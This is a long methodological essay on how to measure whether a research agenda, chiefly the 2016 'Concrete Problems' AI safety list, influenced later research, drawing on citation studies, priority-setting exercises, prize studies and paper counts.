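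The largest of these studies is *The role of trust and authority in the citation behaviour of researchers* (2015), with 87 interviewees in the UK and the USA. The interviewers asked about particular references in one of each person's publications, which is better than asking about citing in general, because people tend to report good habits. The most common reason for citing a work, at 24%, was that the interviewee knew the cited authors or their work. In another 15% of cases, the reason was that the work was a classic.

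### What happened after 25 Top 10s

All of these interviewers asked about ordinary papers. The closest precedent for priority lists is a study of the James Lind Alliance, a British initiative founded in 2003 that brings patients, carers and health professionals together in partnerships. Each partnership agrees on a Top 10 of research priorities for a condition such as asthma or eczema. For *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020) interviewed 20 people who knew 25 of these partnerships between them. Thirteen had led a partnership, three were patients who had taken part in one, and four (three researchers and a funder) had used the priorities to develop research proposals. The telephone interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes.

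By their own account, researchers tended to use a priority as a framing citation, to strengthen the case for a study they already planned. One called the Top 10 great for the parts of an application about the need for the research and its likely impact. Staley and colleagues heard of nobody who had changed their plans to take up a priority, or who had dropped a topic because it was missing from a list.

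Three researchers is a very small sample. Even if half of all researchers who used a Top 10 had changed their plans, there would be a one in eight chance that none of these three had. But the study's design would tend to produce stories of influence. Staley and colleagues looked for researchers who had worked with a Top 10, and one of their topics was how researchers had worked with the lists. The two interviewers had long experience of developing or supporting such partnerships, and the Alliance's secretariat helped to find some of the interviewees. Nobody reported a change of plan despite this, which makes the finding more convincing than the numbers alone would.

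The partnership may have affected whether research happened at all, even if it didn't change anyone's plans. Some interviewees said it had given them the confidence and motivation to persist with a grant application. If one of them would otherwise have given up, question 5 would reveal the effect, but a question about changes of plan would not.

The interviews also help explain why some lists had little effect. Seven years after the partnership on Lyme disease, no research in the UK had addressed its priorities. The origin and treatment of the chronic form are in dispute, and the patient organisation in charge had been unable to recruit any clinical researchers to the steering group. In another case, a funder invited proposals on one of a partnership's questions without consulting anyone involved, and worded the call so badly that nobody could write a proposal to answer it. Someone counting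 citations would find nothing in either case, and would not learn that a funder had tried to act on one of the lists.

Staley and colleagues could not check what people told them against data on impact across all the partnerships, because they had none. They knew of no formal audit of how many Top 10 topics had received funding.

### Asking the people who wrote the list

A priority list's authors are easy to find, but they have a motive to believe it worked. Hawwash and colleagues emailed 52 first and last authors on 28 nutrition priority exercises and received 18 usable answers. When asked whether the paper had informed scholarly thinking, "for example by influencing the choice of studied topics or the allocation of grants", fifteen said yes and three said no. Yet only about 8% of the papers that cited such lists acted on an item.

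Both results could be accurate, because it is much easier to inform people's thinking than to prompt a study. But the answer options probably contributed to the difference too. When Hawwash and colleagues asked whether funders had used the results, eight authors said yes, eight said maybe and two said no. No other question offered "maybe". If the question about scholarly thinking had offered it, some of the 15 would presumably have chosen it. The authors were not simply boasting, though, since only half said they were satisfied with the outcome and impact of their exercise.

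Authors who think their list was ignored may be less willing to fill in a survey about it. The share saying yes would fall from 83% to 29% if all 34 people without a usable answer had said no, and rise to 94% if they had all said yes.

A list's authors know things that nobody else does, such as which funders contacted them. Asking them for names would be more useful than asking for an overall verdict. If a "Concrete Problems" author can name a student who wrote to say that the list had given them a topic, an interviewer can ask that student the eight questions.

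### Memory, courtesy and disagreement

An interviewer who contacts the speech researcher in 2026 is asking about a decision made in early 2017. By now the researcher may have cited the list in several papers and taught it to students, and it may seem to have been there from the start. A dated document, such as a grant proposal, an email to a supervisor or the first version of the code, may show that the researcher had chosen the question before hearing of the list. In nutrition, one of the lists whose authors answered the survey dates from 2000, so they were judging its effects over roughly two decades.

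Courtesy may be a bigger problem in AI safety than in nutrition. The field is small, and two of the 2016 list's six authors later co-founded Anthropic, where many safety researchers would like to work. A junior researcher might hesitate to tell an interviewer that the list made no difference. But researchers also like to think their ideas are their own, which would lead them to understate how much they took from the list. Confidential interviews by someone unconnected to the list's authors should reduce the courtesy problem, but would do little to stop researchers from overstating their own originality.

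Two further studies that Tahamtan and Bornmann review suggest that people speak well of the works they cite. In one, Tang and Safer asked 99 psychologists and biologists to rate the references in their own publications. The respondents rated the references as fairly important on the whole, though they had discussed only 3% of them thoroughly in the text. They also gave higher ratings to works by people they knew. The gap between the ratings and the amount of discussion could mean that the cited works had much more influence than the text shows, or that researchers overrate works they cite.

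In the study with 87 interviewees, nearly all said that they had read the cited works carefully. But Ramos and colleagues examined the text of 212 papers citing two popular articles on how people use plants, and concluded that authors barely read what they cite, or read it superficially. The fields differ, but the methods probably explain part of the disagreement, because few people will tell an interviewer that they cited something without reading it properly.

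Reading the text is no substitute for asking the authors, though. *Readers' perceptions of authors' citation behaviour* (Willett, 2013) compared the reasons authors gave for their citations in ten library and information science articles with the reasons readers independently suggested. Across 45 assessments, the readers identified the authors' reasons only to a very limited extent, and they understood the same citations in very different ways.

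This is a problem for anyone coding citing papers. The two experts who labelled citations for Valenzuela and colleagues nearly always agreed, but they only had to decide whether a citation was important. Two coders can agree about that and both be wrong about why the author included it. Willett's comparison, however, depends on the authors' accounts being correct. If authors forget or tidy up their reasons, some of the mismatch between coders and authors is the authors' mistake, and ten articles from one field can't show how much.

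### Influence without a citation

Interviewing only researchers who cited the agenda would miss those it influenced who didn't cite it, and there may be many of them. In *Problems of citation analysis*, MacRoberts and MacRoberts (2010) examined articles in biogeography, the study of where species live, to work out what had influenced them, and found that most of the influence went uncited. Biogeographers cited some types of influential article but not others, and they made extensive use of work that is seldom or never cited.

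It is unclear whether agendas are among the types of influence that authors leave uncited. Examining an article's content is a good way to find a fact or method that the author used without credit, but a topic taken from an agenda looks the same as one the author thought of independently. MacRoberts and MacRoberts's approach would therefore probably miss most of an agenda's uncited influence, and researchers would need to interview people who don't cite the agenda to find it.

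Uncited influence also makes a missing citation weaker evidence that the agenda didn't cause the paper. In the invented example of the famous list, 95% of influenced authors cited the list, so a paper without the citation had only a 3% chance of having been caused by it. If only 75% had cited it, that chance would be 14%.

Ideas can also become so familiar that people stop citing their source. Robert Merton called this "obliteration by incorporation". For example, people who write about natural selection rarely cite Darwin, even though he influenced them.

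"Scalable oversight", the name of one of the five problems on the 2016 list, might be an example from AI safety. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collected 26 anecdotes about AI systems that surprised the people who built or studied them. They write in their discussion that "even scalable oversight" would leave open whose values a system should follow, and they cite nothing for the term, although they cite the 2016 list several times for reward hacking.

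The example is only partly convincing. A citation count would still include Dharna and colleagues' paper, since it cites "Concrete Problems", and someone reading the citing sentences would miss only the connection to oversight. The term has also shifted in meaning. Amodei and colleagues were mainly concerned with people who can check a system's work only now and then, whereas Dharna and colleagues worry that people may be unable to judge the work of systems with more knowledge than they have. Dharna and colleagues cite OpenAI's 2023 announcement of its "superalignment" research for this problem, and may have taken the term from there or from another paper that uses it.

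A proper test would be to sample papers that use the term from each year since 2016 and record whether they cite the list, a later paper or nothing for it. If the share citing nothing has grown, the term is becoming standard vocabulary. If authors have switched to citing later papers, those papers now get the credit, though the list may still influence research through them. Even then, the list may have affected only the wording. Somebody would have to ask researchers whether they got the problem from the list as well as the name.

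### What acknowledgments and funding statements add

Acknowledgments record help that a reference list leaves out. Amodei and colleagues thanked Krakovna, Legg and Orseau, so we know that these three, who co-wrote the 2020 paper on side effects, had seen the list before it came out. A missing name is much weaker evidence, since authors choose whom to thank and seldom mention documents.

Names in acknowledgments can also suggest a connection that isn't there. Dharna and colleagues thank Christiano for an anecdote, and thank both him and Amodei for making public some of the work that the collection draws on. Both men co-wrote the 2016 list, so anyone searching acknowledgments for its authors would wrongly count this as a link to the agenda.

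Who appears in acknowledgments depends on a team's rules for giving credit. People who submitted anecdotes for an earlier collection in 2018 became co-authors. This caused many difficulties, so Dharna and colleagues named contributors in the paper instead. Under the old rule, Christiano might have been a co-author. A study that excludes papers sharing an author with the agenda would then have excluded this one, even though his contribution was a story about a language model that turned every text into a wedding party.

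A funding statement can connect a paper to a priority list that the paper never cites. The National Institute for Health Research (NIHR), a British public funder, called for research on managing continence problems in response to a priority from the James Lind partnership on childhood disability. Researchers and parents of disabled children applied together and won the grant. A reader could trace one of their papers to the grant, the grant to the call, and the call to the partnership's Top 10. That would be unusually good evidence that the list affected whether the research was done, although the researchers might have found money for a similar study elsewhere.

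Most funding statements are far less informative. Hawwash and colleagues report no outside funding and say that a Ghent University research fund supported the first author. Neither fact indicates why they chose to study priority lists.

Grant applications contain more information, but applicants have a reason to exaggerate. According to Staley and colleagues, some research charities measure the impact of a Top 10 list by counting how many applications address one of its priorities, and ask applicants to tick a box if theirs does. Some interviewees worried that researchers would make a favourite idea fit a broad priority, or claim a match without justifying it. Some charities assumed that the patients and carers who help review applications would notice, but they weren't sure how reviewers assessed such claims. Even an accurate tick doesn't show that the list determined the outcome, because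 none of the charities in the study funded only Top 10 topics.

### When authors say where a project came from

Researchers occasionally explain in print what led to their project. Dharna et al. reprint the call for anecdotes that they sent to colleagues and posted on social media. In it, they write that the decision to expand the 2018 collection was "driven in part by the response of the AI Safety community". As evidence of that response, they cite three publications and mention a course at UC Berkeley.

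This is better evidence than most citations provide, because they wrote the call while still gathering material and weren't relying on memories from years later. Anyone can also check whether the three publications used the 2018 collection. But the cause they name is interest from readers of an earlier paper, not an agenda, and a coder would not find that cause by looking at their citations of "Concrete Problems".

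The call was also meant to persuade busy people to send in stories, and telling them that safety researchers had found the last collection valuable is a good way to do that. Dharna and colleagues also mention in the call that the 2018 paper covered only evolutionary methods, a narrow area of AI, and they write in the introduction that such anecdotes mostly circulate informally and are seldom properly documented. They might have wanted to write a sequel for these reasons alone.

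"In part" could therefore refer to the sequel's existence, its timing or its content. An effect on content is the most plausible, because the call is especially for behaviour that people could see as unsafe, and its first example is hacking a reward function. To learn more, an interviewer would have to ask the five authors what they would have done if safety researchers had ignored the 2018 paper. One of them, Krakovna, works on AI safety herself, so some of the community's response may have come from within the team.

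## Comparing dates and topics with and without the agenda

Dated records can show when a project began without relying on anyone's memory. If researchers began a project before they could have read "Concrete Problems", that paper can't be the reason they started it.

Several kinds of record could help to date the invented 2018 paper on toy environments for safe exploration:

- Grant proposals: the student or a supervisor may have described the environments in an application, typically months before starting work.
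- Registrations: medical researchers publicly register trials before they recruit patients, with a date and a description of the plan. Machine learning researchers rarely do anything similar.
- Code history: version-control software stores a date with every change. Authors can alter these dates, though, and many teams publish their code only once it is finished.
- Workshop versions: researchers often present a short, early version of a project at a workshop, perhaps a year before the full paper.
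- The first preprint: this can be much earlier than the official publication date. Jin, Ma and Uzzi's *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020), for example, came out as a preprint in December 2020 and in a journal ten months later.

Each record shows only that the project had begun by that date, so the earliest record is the most useful. Conference deadlines can also help date a project. Papers for the December 2016 NeurIPS conference were due in May, a month before the list came out. If one of those papers cites the list, its authors almost certainly added the citation after submitting.

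A record of the project from before June 2016 shows that the list didn't prompt it, but the list may still have changed the project's content. Suppose the student's group had presented a single maze at a workshop in May 2016, and the full paper contained a suite of environments whose dangers a clever agent could predict. Amodei and colleagues recommended such a suite, so the list might explain the difference between the two versions.

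A record from after June 2016 is much less informative. The invented speech recognition project began in early 2017, when the list had been public for about half a year, but the researcher had not read it.

Early drafts complicate the dating. If someone who had seen a draft of the list began a project on side effects in April 2016, the draft may have prompted the project even though the list had not yet been published. Showing that the project was independent of the list's ideas would require a record from before that person saw the draft, and nobody seems to have published the dates when drafts circulated.

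### Extending a topic's own trend

Start dates can rule out the agenda as the cause of some papers, but not of projects that began after June 2016. For those, a researcher can estimate how many papers a whole topic would have had without the agenda.

The simplest method is trend extrapolation, which assumes that the topic would have kept growing at the same rate without the agenda. Suppose a listed topic had 20, 30 and 45 papers in the three years before the list, then 80 and 140 in the two years after. The number grew by half each year before the list. At that rate, the topic would have had about 169 papers in the last two years (67.5 + 101.25). It had 220, so the earlier trend doesn't account for 51 of them, or 23%.

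The list is only one possible explanation for those 51 papers. A new capability, a new funding source or a popular dataset could also have pushed the topic above its trend. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the trend. A straight line through the same three points predicts about 126 papers and leaves 94 (43%) unexplained, and three years of data are too few to show which shape is right.

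### Adding a comparison topic

A comparison topic is similar to the listed topic but is not on the list. Suppose a comparison topic has the same history as the listed one and then reaches 75 and 130 papers.

| | 3 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before | 1st year after | 2nd year after | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed topic | 20 | 30 | 45 | 80 | 140 | 220 |
| Comparison topic | 20 | 30 | 45 | 75 | 130 | 205 |
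| Shared earlier trend, continued | 20 | 30 | 45 | 67.5 | 101.25 | 169 |

Both topics grew faster than their earlier trend, so something other than the list was probably helping them. A difference-in-differences estimate removes this shared growth by subtracting the comparison topic's change from the listed topic's change:

(220 − 169) − (205 − 169) = 51 − 36 = 15

This leaves 15 papers, or 7% of the 220. The 169 cancels out, so the shape of the trend no longer matters when two topics have identical histories. If one topic is much larger than the other, comparing percentage growth makes more sense than comparing numbers of papers.

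If all 220 papers cite the list, a citation count would credit it with all of them, not just the 15 that the comparison attributes to it. The comparison can't identify which 15 papers those are, because it only measures the difference between two totals.

A gap of 15 could also be luck. If the two totals vary like counts of independent random events, the gap has a standard deviation of √(220 + 205), or about 21. Two topics with the same prospects would then differ by at least 15 papers nearly half the time. A convincing estimate needs many listed topics or a much larger effect.

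### When the comparison fails

The method assumes that the two topics would have continued to grow alike without the list. This is doubtful when researchers list topics they expect to become more important, as Amodei and colleagues did. Past paper counts can't reveal whether the same prospects led to both a topic's listing and its later growth. In the example, if the listed topic would have gained 15 more papers than the other over two years anyway, the list had no effect. Researchers may instead list neglected topics with poor prospects, and then the comparison understates the list's effect.

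The list may also affect the comparison topic. Suppose its only effect was to persuade researchers to write seven papers on the listed topic instead of the comparison topic. Without the list, the totals would have been 213 and 212. The comparison would put the list's effect at 15 papers, although the listed topic gained only seven and the field gained none. If the list instead made all safety research more respectable and added 20 papers to each topic, on top of 15 it added to the listed topic alone, its effect on the listed topic would be 35 papers, and the comparison would underestimate it by 20.

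Changes in vocabulary can also make research on a topic appear to grow. If a list popularises a name such as "reward hacking", a search for that name will find few papers from before the list and many from after it, even if the amount of research hasn't changed. The increase in the example could come from 15 papers that use the list's name for work they would otherwise have described differently. A researcher can reduce this problem by defining the topic by its content and applying the same definition to every year.

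Grouping papers by citation avoids the need for search terms, but the groups can change when the map is updated. CSET used such a map in its 2022 brief on AI safety. A major update in August 2021 redrew the groups before the brief came out, so CSET had to point readers to the closest matches in the new map. A famous agenda could also affect the groups directly, because papers that cite the same works are more likely to be grouped together.

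### What happened to topics after a prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) used this design on a large scale to study scientific prizes. The journal version of their study covers 405 prizes, awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, if the winner had worked on them before the prize. They found good matches for 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines.

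For each prizewinning topic, they picked five topics from the same discipline that had not won a prize. They chose these so that, on average, the two groups had the same history in each of the ten years before the prize and in the prize year itself, on six measures:

- the number of papers
- the number of citations
- the citations of the topic's leading scientists
- the number of scientists continuing to work on it
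- the number of new scientists
- the number of the discipline's most cited scientists working on it

They then measured the gap for each year after the prize:

Δ = log(papers on the prizewinning topic) − log(average papers on its matched topics)

In the tenth year, Δ averaged about 0.335, which corresponds to 39.8% more papers on the prizewinning topics than on the matched topics. About 28% of the papers on the prizewinning topics that year were in excess of the number expected from the matched topics. The prizewinning topics also had about 37% more new entrants. The gap began to open in the year after the prize and was still growing a decade later. By the same formula, the listed topic in the invented example is 7.7% ahead in its second year.

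The prizewinning topics varied widely around the average. Only 60% grew more than their own matched topics, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The matching also can't rule out that prize committees are good at spotting topics that are about to grow. Jin and colleagues describe their results as non-causal and say that a firm conclusion may require new data or natural experiments.

They tested some other explanations. The matched topics showed no unusual growth after the prize year, so the year itself didn't explain the gap. Neither did funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The 2,853 prizewinning topics with NIH funding had received no more money than their matches before the prize, and their number of grants stayed about level afterward. Money from other funders could still have mattered.

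Growth was greater when the winner had started working on the topic recently. New topics may have more questions left for newcomers to answer, so a prize may attract more newcomers. But committees that reward recent work may also be choosing topics that were about to grow anyway, so this finding fits both explanations.

### How a prize differs from a list

A prize honours finished work, so it could discourage research by suggesting that the best work on a topic is over. Jin and colleagues discuss this possibility, but their results point the other way. A list is less likely to have this effect because it describes work that remains to be done. But a list can't offer the fame of a major prize or the money that comes with some prizes, so there is no good reason to expect the same 40%.

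Comparison topics are also easier to find for prizes than for agendas. Jin and colleagues quote a 1994 statement by the International Congress of Mathematicians that Fields Medal winners were only a selection from a much larger group of mathematicians with equal impact. If that is true of prizes generally, the topics of people who nearly won make a fair comparison. An agenda normally lists only the problems its writers chose. Formal priority exercises are more promising, because participants often vote on a longer list, and the questions that narrowly lost would be a natural comparison group.

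A prize's effect is also easier to date than an agenda's, because most scientists hear about a prize only when the committee announces it, whereas colleagues can read a draft agenda for months before it is published.

The greatest difference is in the number of cases, because "Concrete Problems" has only five topics. Suppose listing a topic works as well as a prize, so each listed topic has a 60% chance of outgrowing its matches. At least three of the five would then do so 68% of the time. If the list had no effect and the chance was 50%, at least three would do so half the time. Seeing three or more topics outgrow their matches would therefore give a likelihood ratio of only about 1.4, slightly less than a citation to the famous list gave in the earlier example.

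### Following a list forward

A researcher can also start from the items on a list and see what became of them. Madeline Tatum did this for 525 priority questions from the Top 10s of James Lind Alliance partnerships, in a dissertation summarized in *Translating Research Priorities into Funded Research*. Of these questions, 17%, or between one and two per Top 10 on average, had led to funded research that was under way or complete. 45% had led to "translational work", which includes the funded research as well as smaller steps, such as a brief for commissioning a study.

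Unlike a search through citing papers, following a list forward finds research that never cites the list. But the 17% doesn't show how much of the research happened because of the list, since there is no comparison with similar questions that missed the Top 10. If 17% of those also received funding, being on a list made no difference. If only 5% did, being on a list would account for 12 percentage points, or 63 of the 525 questions. In the interviews with James Lind participants, researchers described using priorities to support studies they already planned, which is a reason to take the first possibility seriously.

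Tatum did compare the listed questions with each other, and those ranked higher in a Top 10 were more likely to lead to funded research. Funders may have started at the top of the list, which would be influence, or they may have agreed with the partnerships about what was important. Questions were also more likely to lead to funded research if they specified a patient group, a treatment, an alternative to compare it with and an outcome. Clear questions may be easier to act on, or researchers may tend to write clear questions about studies they are nearly ready to run.

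The result also depends on how long one waits. Synnot, Tong and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of the Cochrane Consumers and Communication Group’s systematic review priority-setting project*, followed up an exercise their group ran in Australia in 2015 and 2016. Patients, health professionals and others helped choose topics for systematic reviews, which are structured summaries of all the research on a question. Three years after the exercise, researchers were working on six reviews that matched the priorities but had published none, so a count of published papers would have put the effect at zero.

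This exercise probably influenced which reviews went ahead, because the group that ran it also oversees the publication of reviews in its area. No one oversees publication for AI safety as a whole. But machine learning papers usually take much less than three years, so the delay would be shorter.

### What AI safety data could support

Until recently, anyone making such comparisons for AI safety would have had to classify the papers first. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Silva and Serena Oduro used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences by their titles and abstracts. They were studying how safety research treats harm to Black communities, but their counts are also useful here. They found 2,182 safety papers, with the number per year rising from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025.

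*How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, reports a similar exercise for three of the largest machine learning conferences, and its code and data are public. The 2026 row excludes NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

| Year | Safety papers | Compared with the year before | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | – | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 2.9 times as many | 0.7% |
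| 2021 | 31 | 1.2 times as many | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.5 times as many | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 2.1 times as many | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 3.7 times as many | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 2.0 times as many | 6.1% |
| 2026 (incomplete) | 999 | – | 8.3% |

Trend extrapolation can badly overestimate an agenda's effect. Suppose somebody had published a safety agenda on the last day of 2023 and nobody had ever read it. From 2021 to 2023, the number of safety papers grew by about 80% a year, which predicts roughly 511 papers for 2024 and 2025 together. There were 1,114. Someone might credit the extra 603 papers (54% of the total) to the agenda, even though nobody had read it. Silva's counts jump at the same point, from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024.

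Solving this requires comparing safety topics that the agenda lists with safety topics that it doesn't. Comparing safety with the rest of machine learning wouldn't work, because the total number of accepted papers grew far more slowly, by about a third from 2023 to 2024. Both datasets divide safety papers into topics, so they could support a study of an agenda from about 2023 or 2024 that named some of these topics and left out others. The number of papers per topic would often be very small, though. Silva found only 34 safety papers in 2020 to divide among 19 topics, and only two papers in six years on "control", meaning methods for constraining systems that might not be trustworthy.

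The data start too late for "Concrete Problems", since neither dataset has any papers from before 2016. The categories also fit the paper poorly, because only one of its five problems, scalable oversight, has its own category in either dataset. Silva deliberately puts general research on reliability in a separate class, so much of the work on distributional shift wouldn't count as safety.

Silva also adapted the safety topics from published agendas, including the first Singapore Consensus. This is a sensible way to describe the field, but it makes the agendas' influence harder to test. A comparison needs topics that all of the agendas left out, and those topics may have no category.

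A topic can appear to decline when measured by its share of papers but not by its number of papers. Silva reports that agent foundations, the theoretical study of how goal-directed systems reason, fell from 17.6% of safety papers in 2020 to 0.6% in 2025. But there were about six such papers in 2020 and eight in 2025, so the share fell because the rest of the field grew enormously.

### How the definition of safety changes the trend

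Roytburg and Miller classified papers from many of the same conferences, using a broader definition of safety than Silva's. Silva's dataset includes 1,882 of the papers they labelled as safety, but Silva gave only 27.3% of these the same label and classified most of the others as reliability or general machine learning. Silva explains that Roytburg and Miller's definition follows an earlier agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues that counts robustness as safety. Agendas can therefore affect which papers people count as safety research, whether or not they affect the research itself.

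Broader definitions can give very different growth rates. *AI safety*, a statistics page from CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), lists 11,829 articles with at least one US author from 2019 to 2024. That is 21% of the world total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. US output grew by 66% over the period, whereas safety papers at the three conferences in the LessWrong dataset went from nine to 370. ETO covers far more than conference papers, so the two aren't directly comparable, but a list that seemed to grow faster than one of these trends might grow much more slowly than the other.

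ETO notes in *How we define AI safety tools* that AI safety research has no widely accepted definition. A study of an agenda should therefore report its result under more than one definition.

Labeling errors do less harm if they are similar for listed and unlisted topics. A second language model checked a sample of Silva's papers and agreed with the first on 85% of them about whether safety or ethics was a main concern, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. The models also read only titles and abstracts, where authors choose their words to attract readers. If an agenda makes certain words fashionable, the errors might well change after the agenda comes out.

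### Older maps and the 2016 list

Older studies do cover the years around "Concrete Problems". CSET's 2022 brief found almost no papers before 2014 in the groups related to robustness. Growth began slowly around 2015 and sped up around 2017. Most of these papers concern adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a system fail, such as a photo of a school bus that a model labels as an ostrich. The faster growth came a year after the list, but CSET connects the timing to two papers from 2014 and 2015 that introduced the idea. Adversarial examples are not one of the five problems, so their growth shows how fast a related topic could grow without being a main item on the list.

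They would still be an imperfect comparison for distributional shift, because both topics belong to the study of robustness and the list may have drawn attention to both. CSET also left "distributional shift" out of its search terms because researchers use the phrase in many areas of machine learning, so it is hard to follow that topic with the map.

Interpretability is another possible comparison topic, since it is also not among the five problems. It grew rapidly in the second half of the 2010s, but CSET suggests that a 2016 European privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, may have encouraged some of that research by raising the prospect of a right to an explanation. If so, interpretability had a separate stimulus in the same year the list appeared, and using it as the comparison would understate the list's effect.

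Research on reward learning, where a system learns what people want instead of being given a fixed goal, grew more steadily. This topic is close to scalable oversight, but CSET thinks much of the work was done for other reasons, such as making robots more responsive to their users.

"Concrete Problems" belongs to a group of 1,268 publications on AI risks and the future of AI, in which it was the second most cited work, after Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*. CSET describes the group's growth as steady since 2010. If the paper's list of five problems had had a large effect, the group might have grown faster after 2016. But CSET judged only about 41% of the group relevant to AI safety, and papers on the five problems may be in other groups.

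Another early study, *AI safety* (2020) by Jurić and colleagues, found a significant increase in AI safety research since 2015. The June 2016 list can't have caused the papers from 2015, and most of those from 2016 were probably under way before it came out. So the list didn't start the increase, though it could have made it larger or longer.
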